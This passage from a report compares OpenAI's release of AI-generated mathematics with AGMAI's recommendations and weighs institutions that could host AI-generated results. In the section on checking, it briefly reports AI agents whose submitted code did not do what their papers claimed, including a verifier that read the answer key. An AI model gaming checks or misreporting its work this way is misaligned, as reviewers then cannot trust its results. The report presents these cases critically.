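OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's recommendations. The table compares them with what the company did, as described in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and by Constantin and by Leech and colleagues.

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did |
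|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Refused |
| Search the literature, cite related ideas and write readable papers | Promised better citations and explanations in future releases |
| Deposit results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring community hosts |
| Give each paper a permanent identifier and record changes | Gave each paper a citation block and promised to keep earlier versions public |
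| Publish the model's name, the prompts, a reasoning summary, the time and the cost for each result | Published prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average computing time |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state which are formalized | Published complete Lean proofs for about 42%, with more to follow |
| Report failed attempts and how the problems were chosen | Reported that it had tried about 4,000 problems |
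| Pay for human understanding through existing nonprofits | Promised money for workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The number of attempts was one of the most useful things OpenAI disclosed. It implies a success rate of about 9%, while Leech and colleagues note that the company had earlier announced 45%. The later problems may have been harder, which is why AGMAI also wanted to know how the company chose them.

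OpenAI had less excuse for leaving out most of the prompts. It published prompts for ten results, fewer than 3% of the groups. If nearly every paper came from one prompt, the company could have included the rest with little effort, and they would have supplied much of the minimum record that any AI output needs. It could have kept commercially valuable prompts private for a while.

GitHub does part of a repository's job, because it stores each change and lets anyone copy the files. But OpenAI manages the collection and could delete or move the files, so a citation block does not guarantee that a reader will still find the paper in 20 years. OpenAI has promised to keep old versions, and there is no sign that it intends to break that promise. Still, as users of Meta's protein atlas discovered, a scientific record should not depend on a company's priorities staying the same.

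### One sign error, three withdrawals

On 7 October, less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One had a wrong plus or minus sign, which invalidated its argument. The other two relied on a construction from that manuscript, so they failed as well, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues call this normal for advanced mathematics, and the total is only about 2% of the manuscripts. But it includes only errors that somebody found within four days, so it is weak evidence of how many remain in the papers that no computer has checked.

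The withdrawals show why a host should record which papers depend on which. Several manuscripts in the collection build on others. One 62-page paper concludes that no procedure can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its argument uses two other new manuscripts, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. If each of the three had a 95% chance of being right (an invented figure) and any errors were independent, the whole argument would have about an 86% chance of holding (0.95³).

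As with protein designs, if each paper listed the earlier records it uses, software could find every paper that a correction affects. Mathematicians could also use these lists to decide what to check first, because an error does more damage in a paper that ten others use than in one that no others use.

OpenAI handled the withdrawals well. It gave the reason in a public log the next day, whereas NCBI left no such notice when it removed the Wuhan coronavirus sequences. An independent host could require the same of every company, including one that would prefer to remove an embarrassing paper quietly.

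### Computer-checked proof as a quality flag

A complete Lean proof would have exposed the wrong sign, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones. Formalization is therefore a far stronger quality flag than AlphaFold's confidence scores, which are only estimates.

Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, or about 156 if they counted by group. OpenAI said only that it had formalized "many" of the proofs. The share may have risen since October, because the company promised to add more. The model has proved the theorems in that 42%. For the rest, readers have the manuscripts and OpenAI's warning, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". That catalogue, which covers mainly computer science and combinatorics, puts a "Lean" badge on each group that has a formal version.

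Before relying on a badge, readers also need to know whether the proof is complete. Lean lets an author write the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, or add an unproved assumption called an axiom. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze about the August release, found no "sorry" in the ten main files and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

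The other is whether the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, which a person still has to confirm. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negatives. An author who forgets this can easily write a statement that looks right but means something else, and Lean will still accept a correct proof of it.

Leech and colleagues report that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's collection matched the original problems. A specialist can make that comparison much faster than they can check a proof. For example, the formal statement of the zeta-function result is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function, while the manuscript is 199 pages long.

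A host could therefore show readers how far the checking has gone:

| Label | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|
| Not formalized | The proof may contain errors that no one has found |
| Formalized apart from standard results | A computer has checked the new steps, but the proof also relies on accepted theorems that it has not checked |
| Complete Lean proof | The theorem, as written in Lean, is proved |
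| Statement confirmed | A named specialist has found that the theorem matches the original problem |
| Explained | Mathematicians have published an account of why it is true |

AGMAI itself suggested the second label, for cases where a full formalization would take too long. The last label matters because a Lean file can run to thousands of lines and pass a computer's check, yet explain very little to a human reader.

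### Should mathematicians work with OpenAI?

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) condemned the release a day later. Its communications group said in *Statements* (2026) that mathematicians had not asked for this work, and called publishing over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". It pointed out that OpenAI had cited AGMAI's advice while ignoring AGMAI's first request. It rejected the claim that the release advanced the subject and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

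On the day of the release, OpenAI had said it would keep testing internal models because this helps it develop better tools for mathematicians, and that it was working to release the model responsibly. Developing better tools is a good reason to test models on difficult mathematics, but a weaker reason to use famous open problems, because a company could learn a lot by testing a model on recent human results that it had not seen in training.

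AHM is right that OpenAI followed the advice selectively, but the release seems to have advanced mathematics at least a little. Four other manuscripts in the collection cite the zeta-function paper, and follow-up work had appeared by 10 October. The stronger objection concerns access. Constantin reports AGMAI's warning that research on proprietary models could create "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". Publishing the proofs does not solve that problem, because other mathematicians still cannot use the model to extend them.

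Two weeks before the release, Hairer (2026) had defended cooperation with AI companies in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. He wrote that mathematicians could hardly complain about poor publication standards if they refused to answer when a company asked how to do better. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had by then endorsed the open letter calling on AI companies to help fix the problem, and he thought it would be hypocritical to refuse the first chance to talk to one. He expected companies to use the group's statements for publicity and accepted that they could ignore its advice.

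Jerome Buzzi replied under Hairer's post that AI companies could easily have hired mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had cared. He thought mathematicians should spend their energy organising themselves.

The October release gives both of them some support. OpenAI published its failure count and funding plans after AGMAI asked for them, so the advice probably had some effect. But nobody could make the company follow advice it disliked. AGMAI can only publish its disapproval, whereas the funders behind the Bermuda Principles could refuse a laboratory its next grant.

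### The Harvard summit and the search for a host

On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to plan for such changes. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that mathematicians build connected, curated repositories and accept repositories for AI-generated results as a legitimate new way to publish. It also recommends using formal proof to supplement ordinary mathematical practice, with specialists guiding the shared libraries of definitions and theorems that Lean proofs use. Authors would remain responsible for their claims even after a computer had checked them.

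Its boldest proposals would change how mathematicians receive credit. Most of it has long gone to whoever first proves a theorem. The summit's participants want to move away from this, especially where an AI tool can produce the argument with little work. Universities would give more credit for explaining a proof clearly, asking a good question or maintaining a shared resource. Turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics would count as an important contribution in its own right.

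This would give people a reason to study OpenAI's manuscripts. A young mathematician who spends six months explaining somebody else's proof currently has little to show a hiring committee. OpenAI's workshops may help, but they last only a few days, and mathematicians' careers depend on what universities reward.

One of the summit's suggestions was that papers using a result should cite whichever account of it is most helpful to the reader. This could make Miller's problem worse, because the people who had the original idea might not be cited. A repository could prevent this by linking every explanation to the manuscript it explains, and every manuscript to the earlier work it uses.

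Formalization also caused a dispute about delay. OpenAI had said it was waiting for a complete Lean proof before releasing another result. In late October AGMAI asked it to release the result immediately, arguing that the company now had the proof and there was "no scientific reason" to wait. AGMAI expressed respect for the scientists OpenAI had asked to lead the work, but insisted that everyone should have the same access. The Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the request on 27 October.

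AGMAI had foreseen this in September, when it advised companies to publish a paper with its formalization status clearly labeled if completing the Lean proof would take too long. A label has most of the benefit of a delay, since readers who want certainty can wait for the Lean proof while others start work. The withdrawals of 7 October are a reasonable argument for some checking before publication, but they also show how quickly errors in a public paper can be found.

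As of early December 2026, two months after the release, there was no public sign that OpenAI had agreed on a community host. The manuscripts were still hosted mainly in the company's own GitHub repository.

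## Which institutions could look after AI-generated results, and how do they compare?

OpenAI has not yet found an independent host for its manuscripts, and other developers will soon have to decide where to keep theirs. The options are the company that made the results, a public scientific archive, a partnership between the two, a government platform, and the preprint and community servers that researchers run for one another. Experience with DNA sequences is only a partial guide to this choice, because AI results differ from sequences in four ways.

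### Results that a computer can make again

A laboratory that loses the only sequence of a virus from a patient who has since recovered cannot take another sample. By contrast, anyone who has an AI model and its inputs can often repeat a prediction, so a host could delete the file and recompute the prediction on request.

Deleting predictions saves money only when they are very cheap to recompute. Suppose a million predictions take up one megabyte each, storage costs $20 per terabyte a month and a graphics processor costs $2 an hour. Storing them all costs $240 a year. If each takes one second to compute, recomputing them all costs about $560, so storage costs more after a little over two years. But the protein complexes that EMBL-EBI and its partners predicted in 2026 took about half an hour of processor time each. Recomputing a million of those would cost about $1.1 million, enough to store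 them for more than 4,000 years.

Recomputing also works only while somebody still has the model, and many models produce different output each time they run. A host should therefore delete a prediction only if repeating it takes little compute, no paper cites it and the host holds the model's weights. Few results worth depositing will meet all three conditions, so most hosts should keep the files.

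### Results chosen from many failures

A sequencing centre usually deposits most of what it sequences, but an AI developer may deposit only the best few of several thousand attempts. The discarded attempts affect how far users should trust the deposited ones.

Suppose a laboratory designs 100 proteins, ten of which would work. A computational screen passes 90% of the working designs and 1% of the others, so about ten designs pass, and nine of them work. A company designs 10,000 proteins, ten of which would also work, and uses the same screen. Nine working designs pass along with about 100 failures, so only about 8% of the designs labeled "passed" work. Users cannot tell the two collections apart unless the host asks how many designs each group made.

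This matters much less for a complete Lean proof, which is valid however many attempts came before it.

Hosts can also encourage producers to report failures. alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, led an experiment in which 936 AI agents run by 35 laboratories shared a preprint server for twelve weeks. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, the agents cited both equally often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Companies may be harder to persuade, because a long list of failures makes a product look worse.

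### Few companies, many users

Private companies have made most of the large collections of AI results so far, and had no obligation to share them. In *Making European Science Flourish in the AI Age*, Wareham (2026) calls Google DeepMind's release of AlphaFold's code a rare case, because companies usually guard their technology. His policy brief grew out of events held with Google DeepMind, but this point doesn't flatter the industry. He adds that the datasets most useful for scientific AI are often the hardest to share.

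Production is spreading, however, because anyone can now rent a capable model. About two-thirds of the agents in the alphaXiv experiment ran on Anthropic's Claude models, but they worked for 35 laboratories. Hosts will increasingly receive results from thousands of people who use a few companies' systems.

That could make record-keeping easier. If those few companies attached a signed note of the model, version and date to every output, thousands of depositors would not have to enter those details themselves. It is also far easier for a host to ask five companies to attach the note than to train 10,000 scientists to record the same information.

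### Faster than people can check

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a team whose agents took a few weeks to produce a large body of notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The team estimated that a full review would take months, and released the agents' unedited output so others could examine it.

The alphaXiv experiment suggests when software can do the checking instead. One laboratory's agents founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the authors had mentioned the limitation.

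Running the code worked much better. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. About half of the major criticisms and a fifth of the minor ones overturned a paper's headline conclusion. In other cases, the agent editor found within 15 minutes that the code in three submissions did not do what the papers claimed. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key instead.

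A host should therefore require the code, the data or the Lean file along with the paper. Without them, inexpensive checking mostly produces opinions of little value. Even with them, somebody has to interpret the numbers, and the agents were poor at this. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect.

### Seven questions for a host

These differences make some of a host's qualities more important than they are for sequences. The comparison below uses seven:

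- Independence: could the host publish a correction that embarrasses the producer?
- Permanence: will the record still be there in 20 years?
- Funding: who pays, and how easily could they stop?
- Expertise: do the staff understand both the subject and the upkeep of records?
- Power to correct: can the host label, fix or withdraw a wrong entry?
- Power to restrict: can it keep a dangerous entry from most people while letting some use it?
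- Legal accountability: who can challenge the host's decisions, and where?

### The company that made the results

There is a good case for letting a company host its own results. It has the prompts, the logs, the failed attempts and the model itself, so it can answer questions that nobody else can. It can publish a result as soon as the result is ready, without negotiating with another institution. OpenAI withdrew three faulty manuscripts within a day, faster than most journals would have. A large company can also afford the computing to repeat or extend a calculation. Keeping a dangerous result where it is avoids making another copy that someone could steal.

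Most of these advantages are greatest in the first few months. Later, users mainly need the files to stay where they are, and companies have a poor record on this. Meta released its protein atlas and broke up the team behind it within months. A company also earns money from the model, so it has a reason to publicise successes, say little about failures and explain away errors. When it refuses a critic access, outsiders cannot tell whether it is worried about safety or its reputation.

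The law offers users little protection. They can sue a company that breaks its contract with them, but people who download free data rarely have a contract. Standard open licences also disclaim any guarantee that the data are correct or will remain available.

The company does not need to hold the only copy to keep any of these advantages. It could publish the files on its own website and deposit them with an independent archive on the same day.

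### A public scientific archive

Public archives do best on independence and permanence, because they have no product to sell and have kept records usable for decades. Their expertise is narrow, though. EMBL-EBI's staff know how to handle 50 million protein structures, but they wouldn't be expected to know number theory.

Insecure funding is the main weakness of open biological databases. In *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025), a submission to the European Commission, EMBL warns that many of them rely on short-term competitive grants, sometimes from a single funder. It asks for a dedicated European investment programme and for new services to archive, curate and share AI models and their predictions. EMBL would probably receive some of that money, but the request is reasonable given how heavily its databases are used. In 2024, they received 5.4 billion requests from 6.1 million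 internet addresses in EU countries.

Archives usually leave corrections to the depositor, and few other than those for human genomes can restrict access. Archives also differ in who can hold them to account. Congress's auditors can examine the NIH. EMBL is an intergovernmental organisation and so is generally immune from national courts, which leaves its member governments to hold it to account.

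### A company and a public institute together

The AlphaFold Database shows how well a partnership can work, since it carried on after Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team.

However, a partnership's independence depends on its contract. The company can withhold its best model, insist on restrictive terms or decline to renew. The contract should therefore specify who keeps the full files, the weights and the web addresses if either side leaves, and let the institute publish corrections without the company's approval.

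Standard contracts would help smaller institutes, which may have one lawyer where a company has twenty. The US government's Genesis Mission is supposed to develop some. According to the OECD, the order that created the mission requires the Department of Energy to set up standard frameworks for public-private partnerships.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, leads it. The order gave the department 120 days to plan how to bring in datasets from federally funded research, universities and companies, and 270 days to show that the system could work on at least one scientific problem, according to ANS's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*.

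That system, the American Science and Security Platform, combines supercomputers, experimental facilities, data and AI. One part, the American Science Cloud, connects the national laboratories and 28 research facilities, which until now have required dozens of logins. Berkeley Lab says scientists will share an identity system and can also reach commercial cloud services and leading AI models. Fermilab (2026), the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, provides storage on thousands of hard drives.

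The mission has grown quickly. In July 2026 the government announced more than $5 billion for it, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). By late November it involved 20 federal agencies and 297 research projects at 369 institutions, and the first new supercomputer was running. Partner organisations had contributed $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026).

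Hosting the results on the Genesis Mission platform would offer more computing power than any public archive has, along with long experience of guarding secrets. A little over 1% of the $5 billion would have covered EMBL-EBI's running costs in 2016. But the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes an instrument that "rapidly turns ideas into trustworthy scientific output", and producing results quickly is different from keeping them for 50 years. The laboratories are permanent institutions, but a later president could cancel the mission with another order.

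The platform also depends on companies that supply its tools and on the government's priorities, which include energy and nuclear weapons as well as basic science. The mission's director, Darío Gil, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

The department says it will open parts of the platform to "qualified researchers, innovators, and companies". If any scientist with a university address qualifies, the platform could serve as a general archive. If the department excludes most foreigners, other countries will want their own copies. Americans could at least challenge the department's decisions through Congress or the courts, which is more than a company's users can usually do.

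### arXiv's limits on AI-written papers

Most mathematicians and physicists would look first to arXiv, the main preprint server in their fields. It began in 1991, when the physicist Paul Ginsparg wrote a program to replace an email list that had grown too large, and it recently left Cornell University to become an independent non-profit. CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) describes how volunteer moderators usually glance at the title and abstract, let established authors through with little scrutiny and check newcomers more carefully. According to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, this worked because researchers who posted bad papers damaged their own reputations.

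arXiv holds people responsible for AI-generated work because an AI agent has no reputation to lose. Authors may use AI, but they must report any significant use, answer for everything in the paper and not list an AI system as an author. Since May 2026, they have risked a one-year ban for posting unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" for a ban, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). The ban is also better at catching carelessness than error, since a wrong proof with real references would pass.

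Submissions to arXiv kept rising despite bans. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that they doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026 and produced almost 9,000 support tickets that month. From 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a small share of authors were using up the moderators' time with poor papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks.

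October still set a record, with 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. Growth had averaged about 3% a month over the previous two years, so the cap may have slowed it a little, though one month is not enough to tell.

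Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap, which also counts rejected submissions, makes the pace of science depend on how many hours volunteers can spare. She is right that the rule treats a careful scientist with three good papers like a spammer with three bad ones. But volunteers have limited time, and arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its tools. SocArXiv, a server for social science, went further and turned away most papers about AI for about three months, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

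These rules make arXiv a poor host for a bulk release. At two papers a month, one person would need about 30 years to submit OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. arXiv also requires a human author, and OpenAI argued in August that naming one would misrepresent how its proofs came about. But arXiv is independent, scientists trust it, and it treats posted papers as permanent. A mathematician who has understood one of OpenAI's proofs and written a clear account of it could already post that account there.

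### Servers made for AI papers

*Preprint servers of AI generated papers* argues that AI-generated papers need their own preprint servers. Several now exist, with very different rules.

ProofForum is a site for AI-generated mathematics that Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, built with a few friends and colleagues. Anyone can point out a gap in a proof, repair it, note that somebody has already proved the result, or explain the main idea. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) suggests recording separately who generated a result, who checked it and who made it readable. He also wants the site to show what AI systems have tried without success, so that groups do not pay to repeat failed attempts.

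Trombetti has posted AI-written solutions to open problems in group theory without checking every detail. He says so openly and calls it part of the experiment. It's a fair test of whether anyone else will check them. If nobody does, readers will find plausible proofs of unknown value. A separate registry, Palomar, records proofs that Lean has checked.

GenRxiv accepts AI-generated research in any subject. Each paper must have a human author who has an ORCID (a permanent identifier for researchers) and promises that they have checked the paper. According to its home page, authors need not disclose what the AI did. This keeps submission easy, but a later reader may be unable to learn which model produced a result. GenRxiv is also self-funded and asks for donations, which is an unreliable way to pay for a permanent archive.

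alphaXiv's experiment kept the best records of the three. The agents maintained a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them, and the manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat logs are all public. One agent checked its own paper after a warning, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the test and withdrew it. But the experiment lasted only twelve weeks and dealt mostly with small language models, whose results other agents could easily rerun. Many of the agents also shared the same underlying models and therefore the same blind spots.

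New servers like these are good places to test rules, but until they have secure funding, someone else should keep a copy of what they hold.

### Should the host decide who sees the records?

The question of whether one organisation should both store data and approve access hardly arises for open data. When access is limited, combining the two jobs has practical advantages. The organisation's staff know what the files contain, applicants deal with one office, and the organisation can't blame delays on another. Japan's human genome archive separated storage from approval, and the two organisations responsible are now expected to merge for efficiency.

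A host can deny access to protect itself, as GISAID's critics complained. A company that hosts its own results could turn away the scientist most likely to find a mistake.

Whether a host should also decide who gets access can depend on how much judgement the decision takes. A host can safely apply a clear rule, such as admitting any applicant whose university confirms their job, provided someone outside hears appeals. It should not decide whether a particular biologist can be trusted with a dangerous design. Encryption makes it possible to separate storage strictly from access decisions. The host stores files it cannot read, and an independent committee gives approved users the key. This prevents the host from granting access on its own and means the committee cannot lose the files. The arrangement is slower and costs more, so it makes sense only for the most sensitive records.

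### Fifty million harmless predictions

Suppose a company uses a public model to predict the structures of 50 million proteins from soil bacteria, and the structures pose no obvious danger. If each prediction took ten minutes of processor time, repeating the work would cost about $17 million. Storing the files would cost about $12,000 a year on the earlier assumptions, so keeping them is clearly worthwhile.

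Nobody needs to restrict access to predicted protein structures, so the host's permanence and expertise matter most. There are too many structures for curators to review by hand, so software has to label them. A public archive like EMBL-EBI can match each structure to UniProt, show its confidence score and hide the worst ones from casual users. A partnership between the archive and the company that made the predictions is better if the company will also update them as UniProt changes. The Genesis platform could easily store the files but might not let every foreign biologist use them. arXiv is unsuitable because it is for papers.

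The company should pay the archive for taking the collection. Even a gift of 50 million structures creates work for years, and archives already struggle to pay their staff.

### Five hundred unchecked proofs

Suppose next that a company's model writes 500 proofs, 200 of which have complete Lean versions. If a specialist needs two weeks to check each of the other 300, that will take one person about 13 years. Other mathematicians should not have to wait that long to see the proofs.

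A university library or a scientific society could store the proofs under permanent identifiers, with labels showing how far each has been checked. It would need little money and no power to restrict the proofs, but it would need the power to correct them, because a wrong proof can invalidate others that depend on it. A site like ProofForum could collect comments and repairs, and a registry like Palomar could handle the Lean files. The company would remain responsible for answering questions and for releasing its prompts and failure count.

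A government platform could lend computers to formalize the remaining 300 proofs. The company's website is adequate for hosting the results on the first day, but after that mathematicians need a copy that the company cannot change without telling anyone.

### Two hundred hazardous designs

Finally, suppose a model produces 200 designs for proteins that could be more harmful than known toxins. The companies that screen DNA orders need to see the designs so that their software can recognise similar ones, but almost nobody else needs to see them.

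Being able to recompute the results matters more here than in the other examples. A host could delete the designs to remove any risk of theft, an option that an archive of irreplaceable samples does not have, but the screeners would then have nothing to test against. Keeping the designs secret also achieves little if anyone can download the model and make them again. The first decision is therefore who gets access to the model, and only the developer or a regulator can make it.

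The prompt and settings need the same protection as the designs, because someone could use them to recreate the designs. The public record should show only that the designs exist, when the model made them, who holds them and how to apply for access.

Preprint servers are unsuitable because they exist to make papers public. The company could keep the designs safe for a while, but it should not judge requests from its critics. A government platform has the strongest security, and the government can prosecute leaks, but it might refuse a Brazilian screening company that needs the files as much as an American one does. An independent body like IBBIS, the nonprofit that holds the sensitive data from Microsoft's study, is a better judge of such requests if it has outside experts to hear appeals. In the United States, something like the proposed Pathogen Data Board could set that body's rules.

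### The five hosts compared

The ratings for government platforms are based on the Genesis Mission, which has not yet shown how it would perform as a long-term archive.

| | Producing company | Public archive | Company and institute | Government platform | Preprint or community server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak, because it profits from the model | Strong | Depends on the contract | Weak towards the government, moderate towards companies | Strong at arXiv, varies elsewhere |
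| Permanence | Weak | Strong | Strong if the institute holds a full copy | Lasting laboratories, but a programme that a president can end | Strong at arXiv, weak at new servers |
| Funding | Ample, but can stop at any time | Modest and often short-term | Shared, and at risk if either side leaves | Very large, but political | Small |
| Expertise | Knows the model best | Knows the field and how to keep records | Combines both | Computing, security and many sciences | Volunteer specialists with little time |
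| Power to correct | Fast, but judges its own errors | Can add warnings, while depositors usually make changes | Good if the institute can act alone | Untested | Open criticism, but few people to act on it |
| Power to restrict | Strong, with no outside appeal | Strong where committees exist | Possible, if both agree who decides | Strongest, but may favour national interests | Very little |
| Legal accountability | Courts, though users of free data have few rights | Auditors or member governments | The contract, which users cannot usually enforce | Congress, auditors and courts | Mostly its own rules and appeals |
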